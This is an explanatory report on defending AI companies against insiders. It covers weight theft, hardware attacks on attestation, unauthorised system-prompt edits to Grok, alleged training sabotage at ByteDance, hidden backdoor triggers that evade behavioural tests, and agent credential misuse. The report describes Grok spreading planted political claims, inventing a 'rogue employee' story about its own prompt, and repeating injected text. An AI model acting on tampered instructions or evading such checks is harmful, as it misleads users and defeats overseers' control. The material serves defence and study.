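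Brown and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would add less than two days to the 17. The other method rearranges the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer using little computation, but had much more trouble recovering a whole model. Neither method is ready to be a major part of a company's defences.

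These figures for network theft don't account for people in the server room. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker is not a physical insider and so can't put the weights on a USB drive. A technician who can read the decrypted weights and attach a fast drive can copy them in minutes, with or without compression, and a cap on network traffic doesn't slow the copying. To prevent this, the company needs to disable ports, ban personal devices near the servers, have an escort watch what the technician plugs in, and ideally use a machine that keeps the decrypted weights inaccessible even to someone with physical access.

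### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing is an attempt to protect the data in a server's memory from the staff who run and repair it. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to a protected part of memory, so an administrator who logs in to the server, or a technician who reads the memory modules, sees only scrambled data. Without this protection, memory is usually unencrypted, and the chips can keep their contents for seconds or even minutes after the power is cut, or longer if someone cools them. RAND points to research from 2008 in which a team led from Princeton University recovered encryption keys from memory chips this way.

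The protection is only useful if the AI company can tell that it is switched on. A dishonest administrator could otherwise start an ordinary, unprotected server and let the company load its weights there. Remote attestation addresses this by making the machine prove what it is running before it receives the key. The process usually works like this:

1. The AI company reviews the software for the server and records its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
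2. When the server starts, its hardware calculates the fingerprints of the firmware and software that it loads.
3. The company's key server, which runs somewhere else, sends the machine a new random number. The processor puts this number and the fingerprints into a report, and signs the report with a secret key tied to that chip. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The key server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones.
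5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the protected part of that machine can open it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts to answer requests.

If an engineer starts the server with an extra debugging tool, the fingerprint of its software changes and the server never receives the key to decrypt the weights. The GPU needs similar protection and its own attestation report, because it does most of the computation with the weights.

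Attestation proves which software is running, but it doesn't prove that the software is safe. If the approved version contains a command that exports the weights, the machine will pass every check and the command will still work. The people who can change the list of approved fingerprints are therefore as powerful as those who hold the key, so the company should put them under the same restrictions, including a second person's approval for any transfer of the weights.

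The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, and RAND made it part of SL4. In mid-2024, RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production. Cloud providers have since begun to sell confidential machines with Nvidia GPUs, so a company can no longer put off using it for that reason.

The remaining weakness is hardware access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory modules. From this they recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the key that signs attestation reports. Someone with that key can make an unprotected machine produce a report that looks genuine, and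 the key server will then send that machine the key to the weights. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD servers, needed only about $10 of parts. AMD fixed it with a firmware update, but AMD and Intel say their chips are not meant to withstand physical attacks like TEE.fail.

Chip makers exclude attackers who can open the server from their security guarantees, which is a problem for a company worried about maintenance staff because technicians open servers as part of their job. But the attack leaves traces, because the technician has to shut the machine down, fit a device next to the memory and restart it. The key server can therefore withhold the key from any machine that has been offline without explanation until someone trustworthy has looked inside. It should also accept reports only from chips on the company's own inventory, which stops an attacker from using a key extracted from a server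 bought second-hand.

### The dispute over data-centre staff

People in the field disagree about how much of a threat a cloud provider's staff pose to the weights of its AI customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes the strongest case that the threat is small. It says that its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented machines, gives no employee any way to reach customers' data. The system has no administrator account with full control, even for maintenance, and security chips check that a machine runs only approved firmware. NCC Group, a security consultancy that AWS hired to review the design, found no gaps that would undermine these claims and no sign that an employee could gain such access to any server.

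The sceptics reply that attackers with physical access have defeated one protection after another, and RAND is similarly wary of such access. If they are right, a moderately skilled team with unlimited time at a rack could extract the weights while the servers were using them. Data-centre managers would then be a risk too, because they can arrange for others to work on a server unsupervised, though they may never touch one themselves.

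The two sides disagree largely because they have different attackers in mind. NCC Group examined whether AWS's design gives employees a way in through its software and administrative tools. Its review is good evidence that the design protects against the most common danger, a curious or bribed employee at a keyboard. The Lockbox-style approval systems that other providers offer are weaker because they make exceptions for emergencies. But a design review is little evidence of protection against a team with a logic analyser (a device that records electrical signals) and a couple of days to work undisturbed. The record of hardware attacks is also limited evidence, because researchers carry them out in laboratories, on machines they own, with as much time as they like. A technician with an escort and a 40-minute repair slot would find such an attack much harder.

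A well-designed cloud can largely solve the problem of administrators' access, but unsupervised physical access remains an open problem. An AI company that rents its servers can ask the provider to lock them in a separate cage, report every time someone opens a rack, and take the model off a machine before anyone repairs it. The company should also ask who at the provider can waive these rules, because a promise of escorts gives little protection if a site manager can cancel them. Critics have questioned whether Anthropic's security policy covers such managers.

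### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

The best-documented theft by an insider at a leading AI company was of confidential files, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and wrote software that helped GPUs work efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023.

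The files described the hardware and software that train and run Google's models: the design of its own AI chips (TPUs), the GPU systems in its data centres, and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*, evidence at trial showed that he stole more than 2,000 pages, and the secrets also concerned a network card that Google had designed. Neither document mentions weights in its description of the stolen secrets.

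Google had many of the usual defences. It restricted the files to staff whose work required them, monitored certain transfers out of its network, and logged uploads to outside storage services. Ding copied the text into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as new PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door so he appeared to be at work.

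In December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, this time to a second account. He told Google's investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the 500 earlier files. Google then learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing, and went back through his network activity. It found the earlier files on or about 29 December, 19 months after the first upload.

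*When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) treats the case as an example of the value of early detection and prompt reporting. This reading is generous to Google, whose monitoring caught the last upload but had missed a year of earlier ones. The clue that exposed those came from a conference presentation. The case better supports McConnell's claim that companies must watch how people use their access as well as restrict it, since Ding mostly used permissions he was supposed to have.

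At trial, the defence lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the rest (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Amy Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction, and the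 US State Department has put sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case is weak evidence about the theft of weights, because documents are much smaller. If the 500 files averaged one megabyte each, they would pass through a cap of 100 kilobytes per second in under an hour and a half. Employees also have to read design documents to do their jobs, but hardly anyone needs to read weights. A company can therefore protect weights with caps and restricted tools that would be useless or intolerable for documents. Still, the case shows how long an authorised person can copy material from a company with a large security team before anyone notices. A patient thief could copy weights in less time than Ding had.

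### The Llama and Mistral leaks

The two earlier leaks that RAND mentions did involve weights. In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread beyond anyone's control. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

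Neither company seems to have suffered lasting damage from its leak. Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July, and Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as old.

The leaks started with copies that the companies had handed over, so caps and locked racks in their own data centres would not have stopped them. A company that lets customers run a model on their own premises faces the same problem, because the customer's technicians can reach the machine. The company can deliver the model encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. The customer can then use the weights but not read them, as long as nobody attacks the hardware. Otherwise, the simplest protection is for the company to keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet.

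The copy of Mistral's model carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies its origin. Brown and colleagues consider watermarks the most promising of the three changes to the weights that they tested. In one layer of a model, they hid a 128-bit message that recorded when and where that copy was in use. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and they could still read it without error after further training. A company could use a different watermark for each customer, data centre or group of servers. If a copy leaked, the company could then narrow its search to the few people who had access to that copy.

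The researchers didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. The company also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the mark. It could get one of the Mistral model, which was on a public website, but a thief who runs a stolen copy in private leaves nothing to examine.

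## Stopping and spotting changes to a running model

Altering a running model, unlike stealing its weights, changes what its users get, and adding a single sentence to the system prompt may be enough. Caps on outgoing data don't help against such changes, because nothing has to leave the company.

### What an insider could change

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three routes for corrupting a model already in service: the update channel, the environment the model runs in, and the store from which servers fetch it. Maintenance staff work on all three. They can also change the settings around the model, which is usually easier. The table starts with the changes that take the least effort.

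| What the insider changes | Effort | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes, with almost no technical skill | Odd answers, if the new instruction affects many topics |
| Routing, which decides which model answers a request | Minutes, often for one setting | Worse answers or a different style |
| Safety filters | Minutes to hours | Nothing, unless they ask for something the filter used to block |
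| Adapter, a small file of extra weights | Hours to days, with training data and some skill | Nothing, if the change shows only on rare prompts |
| Weights file | Similar training, plus permission to replace a very large file | The same as for an adapter |
| Values in memory | Days or weeks of specialist work, plus control of the running server | The same, until a restart removes the change |

An adapter is a separate file that adjusts a model's behaviour. Companies use adapters to specialise a model in areas such as legal writing, and an adapter may be less than a hundredth of the model's size. An engineer who can load one can change the model's behaviour without altering the main weights file the company approved.

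How easily a change is noticed depends mostly on how often it affects an answer. A prompt edit that applies only to questions about one small company could go unnoticed for months, whereas a clumsy edit to the weights might ruin every answer within a minute. The effort needed to make a change rises steeply down the table, so a company that guards its weights closely but lets any engineer edit the prompt has left the easier target exposed.

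### The unauthorised changes to Grok

The best-known cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 several users found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI left the prompt open for users to read. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. He thought the system was working as it should. But eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change, which users then caught.

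At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated matters, such as why business software is hard to replace. Users posted screenshots, and xAI responded the next day with a statement, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. It didn't say who had done it, or how.

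Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible. Its statement is not evidence, because a chatbot has no information about who edited its prompt and may repeat or invent a story. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* makes the same point about Grok's description of the instruction.

The review in February failed, which more careful reviewers might have prevented. In May someone bypassed the review altogether, and careful reviewers can't prevent that. The company needs a deployment system that blocks any prompt nobody has approved.

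xAI promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The next serious incident came within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a code update that had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, even though a team was supposed to be watching at all hours. The software developer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the sentences xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating the updates.

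xAI did publish some later changes, including a correction to Grok's prompt that Willison (2025) found on GitHub that same month. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described the releases as regular. But in September 2026 xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update. Either xAI had left its prompts alone for ten months, which is hard to believe of a chatbot in active development, or it had stopped publishing the changes.

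There is less evidence on the other promises. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok repeated text from users' profiles that falsely accused Musk of viewing child abuse material and called for his assassination. Users caused this, not staff, so it isn't evidence about the review process, but it is another case that monitoring failed to prevent. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the added checks work. The July incident doesn't settle the question, because xAI attributed it to a faulty update, not to an employee evading review.

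### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, whom it accused of sabotaging AI model training. The models were not yet in service, but the case led to unusually detailed claims about how tampering can stay hidden.

ByteDance said Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. It said the damage was limited to a research project and didn't affect official projects, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). It sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), which Insurance Journal (2024) called unusually large for a case against an intern. ByteDance also rejected rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost over $10 million. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract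 and to forfeit his wages, according to *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws on Bloomberg.

Tian admitted in an October 2026 podcast that he had used a program, written with the help of an AI model, to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said the other intern had been shutting down other people's work, and he denied interfering with anyone else.

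Within a day, former colleagues published a different account. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), carried by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises their statement, which alleges nearly five months of sabotage from March to July 2024. According to the statement, Tian added random noise to weights that another project relied on. He then altered PyTorch, the library the team used for training, on the shared machines, and reset the dates on the files so they looked untouched. The resulting failures resembled ordinary faults. Colleagues in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause, and they say that Tian attended the meetings and changed his code in response to their search.

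On 30 July, they found the altered code by chance on one machine. The machine's login records listed only its owner and Tian. The next day, a colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder.

The ruling on breach of contract doesn't settle which version is right, and ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the public profiles of three people who had vouched for the statement by name, and found that two were joint first authors on the main project described in the statement. This makes the statement more credible, but they also have a grievance. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when Phoenix published.

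In a separate case, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for tampering with an AI model and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

### Signing the files and comparing their hashes

A hash is a file's fingerprint, as in remote attestation. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash. A company can use this to check that its servers run what it approved:

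1. When a version of the model passes its tests, a protected machine calculates the hash of every file that affects the answers. These include the weights, adapters, system prompt, filter rules, routing settings and the software that runs the model.
2. The machine writes the hashes and a version number in a list, the approved baseline.
3. A hardware security module signs the list with a secret key, after a second person approves the release. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.
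4. Before a server loads the model, it checks the signature, calculates the hashes of its own copies and compares them with the list. If anything differs, it refuses to start.
5. A separate system repeats the comparison while the service runs and alerts the security team to any difference.

The check should run on a separate system because an administrator who controls a server may be able to alter its checking program too. That system should read the files itself or rely on remote attestation, since a compromised server could send back the expected hashes.

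The checks take only minutes even for a terabyte of weights, and a machine can shorten them by checking several pieces of the file at once.

The version number helps prevent an insider from reinstalling an old prompt that the company has withdrawn, which would still carry a valid signature and pass the check. Servers should therefore refuse any version older than the current one unless someone approves the return. Old instructions can also come back by accident, as they did in the July incident at xAI.

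If the former colleagues' account of the ByteDance case is accurate, hashes would have saved them months. They said the trouble with the noisy weights ended when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy from a public website, though nobody suspected sabotage at the time. Comparing the hashes of the two copies would have shown the difference in minutes. Resetting the dates on the PyTorch files would not have hidden changes to them, because a hash depends only on a file's contents. But the team would have had to include PyTorch in the baseline, since a company that checks only its weights would miss changes in the software that uses them.

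### Reviewing, staging and publishing changes

Hashes reveal that a file has changed, but system prompts and filters often change for good reasons, so the company has to control how new versions get approved. Companies usually keep prompts, filter rules and routing settings in version control, as they do program code. Nobody can edit the live copy directly. Instead, an engineer proposes a change, a colleague compares the old and new text, and the deployment pipeline installs only what the colleague has approved.

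Prompt changes need reviewers who understand their effects. A reviewer can often see that a line of code is wrong, but the sentence added to Grok in February was clear English and caused no errors, and the employee who added it thought it would help. A useful rule is to send any change that names a person, company or political topic to someone outside the team that wrote it. The company could also require the author to submit sample answers from before and after the change, so the reviewer can see what it does.

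The archived prompt may also be incomplete. Many systems assemble the standing instructions from several pieces when a request arrives, and other parts of the code can add to them. This could explain how Grok followed a sentence missing from the published version, although an incomplete manual update could too. The company should hash the complete standing instructions, excluding the user's text, just before they reach the model and compare the result with the hashes of approved combinations.

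In a staged release, the company sends a new version to a small share of users first and compares the answers they get with everyone else's. Suppose a service gives ten million answers a day. A bad change that reaches everyone for 16 hours, as one did in July 2025, would affect about 6.7 million answers. If the company first tried the change on 1 per cent of traffic and stopped it after two hours, about 8,300 answers would be affected. That is more than enough to spot a chatbot that brings up South Africa in nearly every conversation. Staged release works just as well against honest mistakes, which are more common than sabotage, and this makes it easier to justify to engineers who resent the delay. It offers little protection against a change that shows only on rare prompts.

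Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check it too. Users found the February instruction after xAI's reviewers had failed to catch it. Publication is useful only if the public copy matches the one in use, so the deployment pipeline should publish each new version automatically. Even then, users have to trust that the company runs the published version.

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products as of April 2026. It has done so since August 2024, but the published versions leave out the descriptions of the model's tools and don't cover business customers who connect their own software to the model, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The EU's code of practice for AI companies requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Readers of the report can compare that prompt with the live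 system, though this doesn't have the same effect as thousands of curious users checking it.

### Why behavioural tests are not enough

A company can also test a model by sending it questions and checking the answers. This catches broad changes and can reveal that an approved prompt has bad effects, which comparing hashes cannot do. But it is a poor way to detect deliberate, rare misbehaviour.

Suppose an insider alters the weights so the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million. Each random prompt has a 0.999999 chance of missing the change, so the chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.999999^10,000, or about 0.99. A test of that size would therefore find the change only about 1 per cent of the time.

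| Random prompts tested | Chance of finding the change |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

If an altered model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day will give about 100 harmful answers daily. Comparing the model file's hash with the original's reveals the alteration at once, however rarely it affects an answer.

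Testing is far less likely to expose the hidden behaviour if the insider chooses a secret trigger, a phrase or pattern that sets it off. Five words picked at random from a list of 10,000 allow 10^20 combinations. A company testing a million combinations every second would need about three million years to try them all, and an ordinary user would almost certainly never type the right one by accident.

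The ByteDance statement describes a case in which people allegedly used the wrong model every day without realising it. The former colleagues allege that Tian, who was developing a new image generator, gave them a free public model called PixArt to test instead. The software reportedly added the word "City" to every request, which they think was meant to stop its pictures from matching those of the public PixArt model. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background, but nobody worked out the cause. The colleague who installed the software had received a finished program whose workings he couldn't read. A rule against installing programs that nobody can inspect, plus a comparison with the hash of the model in training, would have made such a swap much harder.

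Behavioural tests also produce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues list several ordinary reasons a service's behaviour drifts, including changes in what users ask and updates to the documents the model searches. When a test suggests a change, the company should compare the hashes first. If they match, it should then check the model's sources of information and the memory of the running server.

The company can make its tests more sensitive by comparing the probabilities the model calculates for each possible next word, instead of comparing its text. Retraining usually shifts these probabilities slightly on every prompt, even when the answers look the same. The company can record the probabilities for a few hundred fixed prompts and check whether a running server still produces them. It has to allow for tiny differences, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. The method fails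 if the insider has written a program that leaves ordinary requests alone and interferes only when the trigger appears.

### Changes in memory and dishonest signers

A hash check at startup covers the files the server loads. An administrator with full control of the machine could wait until the model is running and then change some numbers in memory, and the file on the drive would still match the baseline.

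Checking the memory directly is harder. Many servers convert the weights to a more compact format as they load them, so the contents of memory don't match the original file. The company then needs a second set of hashes, calculated from the converted weights on a server it trusts. Reading the memory also leaves less capacity for users, and the program that reads it runs on the machine that may be compromised.

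It is usually more practical to make such changes difficult and short-lived. The company can remove debugging tools that write to memory and refuse administrator logins on machines that are serving users. Confidential computing gives stronger protection, but regular restarts are cheaper. If each server reloads the verified files every night, a change in memory lasts at most a day, and the insider has to log in again to restore it, risking discovery each time.

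 Few attackers need to alter memory at all if they can get a bad file approved.

A valid signature, like an attestation report, doesn't prove that a file is safe. A dishonest employee who controls the signing key can approve an altered model, and every server will accept it. Someone without the key can get an altered model accepted by swapping the file just before an honest colleague signs it. The company should not let the people who train a model sign it alone, and should require a second approval for every release. It should also record each signature in a log that the signers can't edit. For prompts and software, two teams can build the release separately from the reviewed text and compare the hashes. This is rarely possible for weights, because repeating a large training run costs too much and seldom produces exactly the same weights.

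### Searching a model for hidden triggers

If an insider plants a trigger during training, before anyone calculates the first hash, the baseline already includes the trigger. The company then has to examine the model without a clean copy to compare it with. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem, starting in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

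Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trigger become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion starts from the bad behaviour and searches for an input that would cause it. It takes much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The main obstacle is the number of possible inputs. An image trigger may be a small patch of pixels, whereas a trigger for a language model can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models and too computationally demanding to run on them.

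A detector that works on one kind of model often fails on another, and the teams had to do substantial new work each time they moved from images to text. Detectors also find weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a deliberate trigger. Finding such a weakness is useful for safety, but it doesn't prove an employee did anything wrong. An investigator would need other evidence, such as records of who changed the training data.

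Nobody has a reliable way to remove a trigger either. The programme's methods could weaken one, but defenders couldn't be certain the model was clean afterwards, and how to remove a trigger without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved. A company that discovers tampering should therefore go back to a signed version from before the suspect had access and repeat the later training. This can be expensive, but it is safer than repairing the altered model. Because a company may need to go back this way, it has good reason to keep a few old checkpoints in the protected store, despite the added risk of theft.

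## Servicing AI agents and the credentials they hold

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as sending email or paying bills. Signatures and hash checks can confirm that it runs the approved model and prompt, but they don't protect the accounts it works in. The user has to give the agent access to those accounts, and an engineer who repairs the agent may gain the same access.

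### What an agent adds to a model server

An agent that chases unpaid invoices needs access to the firm's accounting software, its mailbox and perhaps its payment account, whereas a chat service can answer a question without entering anyone else's systems. The agent gets in with tokens, long strings of characters that a service issues when the customer clicks "allow" and then accepts in place of a password. Many services issue an access token that expires after about an hour, plus a refresh token that the agent's software can exchange for new access tokens for months. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers may keep all their refresh tokens in one database, which is a far better target for an attacker than any single customer's password.

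Zhang and colleagues divide the handling of a request into eight stages. A client program receives the user's request, gets a list of available tools from a tool server, and sends both to the model. The model may search documents or stored memory before it returns a plan. The client then runs the chosen tools, collects the results, assembles a final prompt, gets the answer and delivers it. The middle stages can repeat many times in one task, and when the task fails, an engineer may have to inspect any of them.

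An agent may store a note that one customer always pays late, or that the finance director approves anything under £500, and use it months after the conversation. Some systems keep several users' notes in a shared pool, which Zhang and colleagues list among the ways one user's data can reach another.

An agent's transcript records each step of its work, including whatever its tools returned. Unlike a chat transcript, which mostly holds what the user typed, it may hold whole emails, invoices and bank details from people who have never dealt with the AI company and don't know it has their data.

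### How an engineer could act as the user

An email service usually can't distinguish a valid token sent by the agent from one sent by an engineer. Anyone who can read the token can therefore use it from another computer until it expires or the service cancels it. In a badly designed system, engineers come across tokens in error reports, which often include the full text of the failed request.

Hiding an agent's token from a support engineer does not by itself prevent the engineer from using it. Debugging consoles often let an engineer repeat a failed step or send the agent a test message. If the console works on live accounts, the engineer can tell the agent to forward the finance director's mail, and the agent's software will add the token automatically. The email service's records will show an ordinary request from the customer's agent.

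An engineer who can edit the agent's memory can cause damage after their session ends. A false note about a supplier's bank details could sit unused for weeks until the agent next pays a bill. Read access can also be dangerous, because the agent's transcripts may show login codes and password reset links from the mailboxes it reads. Someone who sees those transcripts as the agent works could take over accounts that the agent has no connection to.

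### Narrowing what the agent holds and what support staff see

The company should first limit what each credential can do, because a token that can do very little is hardly worth stealing. It can apply the just-in-time principle to agents as well as engineers by using a separate program, often called a credential broker, which keeps the refresh tokens and issues the agent a token for one task, such as reading overdue invoices for 15 minutes. Some services offer only broad permissions, such as access to a whole mailbox. The broker can then pass on the agent's requests and refuse any that don't belong to the task, such as an email to an address that appears on no invoice. The few people who maintain the broker then have more power than anyone else in support, so they belong near the top of the access inventory.

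Support screens should hide the remaining secrets. An engineer diagnosing a fault needs to know whether a token is valid, when it expires and what it permits, and a screen can show all of that without revealing the token. If the broker adds the token only after a request has left the agent, the token never enters the model's prompt, the transcript or an error report. Engineers should send test messages and repeat steps on a copy of the agent with invented accounts.

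The company can also mask transcripts with software that replaces names, addresses and account numbers with labels. Each person should keep the same label throughout, or the engineer won't notice that the agent wrote to Customer 4 about Customer 7's debt. Card numbers are easy to find because they follow a fixed pattern, but a sentence in which someone explains that an illness made them pay late is much harder for software to recognise. If the software catches 99 per cent of sensitive items and a transcript contains 50, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Roughly four transcripts in ten would still expose something, so masked transcripts need access limits too.

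The agent and its maintainer also need separate identities. If an engineer has to work inside a customer's account, the session should run under the engineer's own name, and the customer should be able to see it. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the finance director, the agent or the engineer sent an email. Separate identities also let the company suspend either the engineer or the agent while the other keeps working. Every agent needs a named owner too, because an agent left behind by the employee who set it up is much like the key that still worked after a Cisco engineer had left the job.

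Finally, the company needs a quick way to stop the agent, cancel its tokens and end any support sessions. Deleting a token from the company's own database doesn't cancel it, because a stolen copy keeps working until the service that issued the token revokes it. Even after that, some services accept an access token until it expires because they check only its signature and expiry date. The company can find such gaps by setting up a dummy customer with every type of connection, copying the tokens, revoking them and then trying each copy. It should also practise restoring the agent's memory from an earlier version, because cancelling tokens doesn't remove a false note from that memory.

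### A failing invoice agent, repaired twice

Suppose a building-supplies firm reports on a Tuesday that its agent has sent no payment reminders since Friday. The accounting software has renamed the due-date field, so the agent finds no due dates and treats every invoice as not yet due, but nobody knows this when the ticket arrives.

With broad access, the engineer opens an administration console that covers all 2,000 customers. The engineer first suspects the mailbox, so they copy the email token from the settings page and try it from a laptop. The token works, so the engineer reads a week of transcripts, runs the task again on the live accounts and notices that the invoices have no due dates. The repair takes half an hour. The engineer has done nothing dishonest, but the laptop's command history now contains a working key to the firm's mailbox, where malicious software could find it.

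With narrow access, the ticket opens a one-hour session for this firm alone. The screen shows that all three connections are valid, but that since Friday the accounting software's replies have contained a field the agent doesn't expect. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the fields, data types and text lengths of tool results to catch hidden instructions from attackers. Here the same record lets the engineer find an accidental fault without anyone seeing an invoice. In 45 minutes, the engineer confirms the cause on a test copy and submits a correction for review.

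| What the engineer could reach | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | All 2,000, at any time | One firm, for an hour |
| Mailbox | Read and send anything, from any computer | The status of the connection |
| Payments | Order payments through the agent | The status of the connection |
| Transcripts | All of them, in full | This firm's since Friday, masked |
| Memory | Read and change every note | The dates of recent changes |
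| The agent itself | Give it any instruction on live accounts | Give instructions to a test copy |
| Left over afterwards | A copied token and any saved transcripts | Details that the masking missed |

Some faults require the real data. If the agent misreads an oddly worded email, the engineer has to see that email, and the customer can approve the release of only that message. Narrowing support access doesn't limit the reach of the fix, which may go out to all 2,000 customers, so the company still has to control what its deployment pipeline installs.

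### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and North Korea has denied it. The hackers tricked employees, took over their access, and used one of Binance's own AI tools in the process.

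*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, posing as a fictitious company, they approached another engineer who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, they had him download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets.

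Constantin doesn't say what the AI tool was for or which permissions it had. It may have held credentials for the developers' systems, in which case narrower credentials might have stopped the hackers there. Or it may only have found information that helped them get in, in which case limits on what it could read would have mattered more. The answer may take a while to emerge because, according to Binance's chief executive, quoted by Greig, the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Binance hired three outside firms in late November to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

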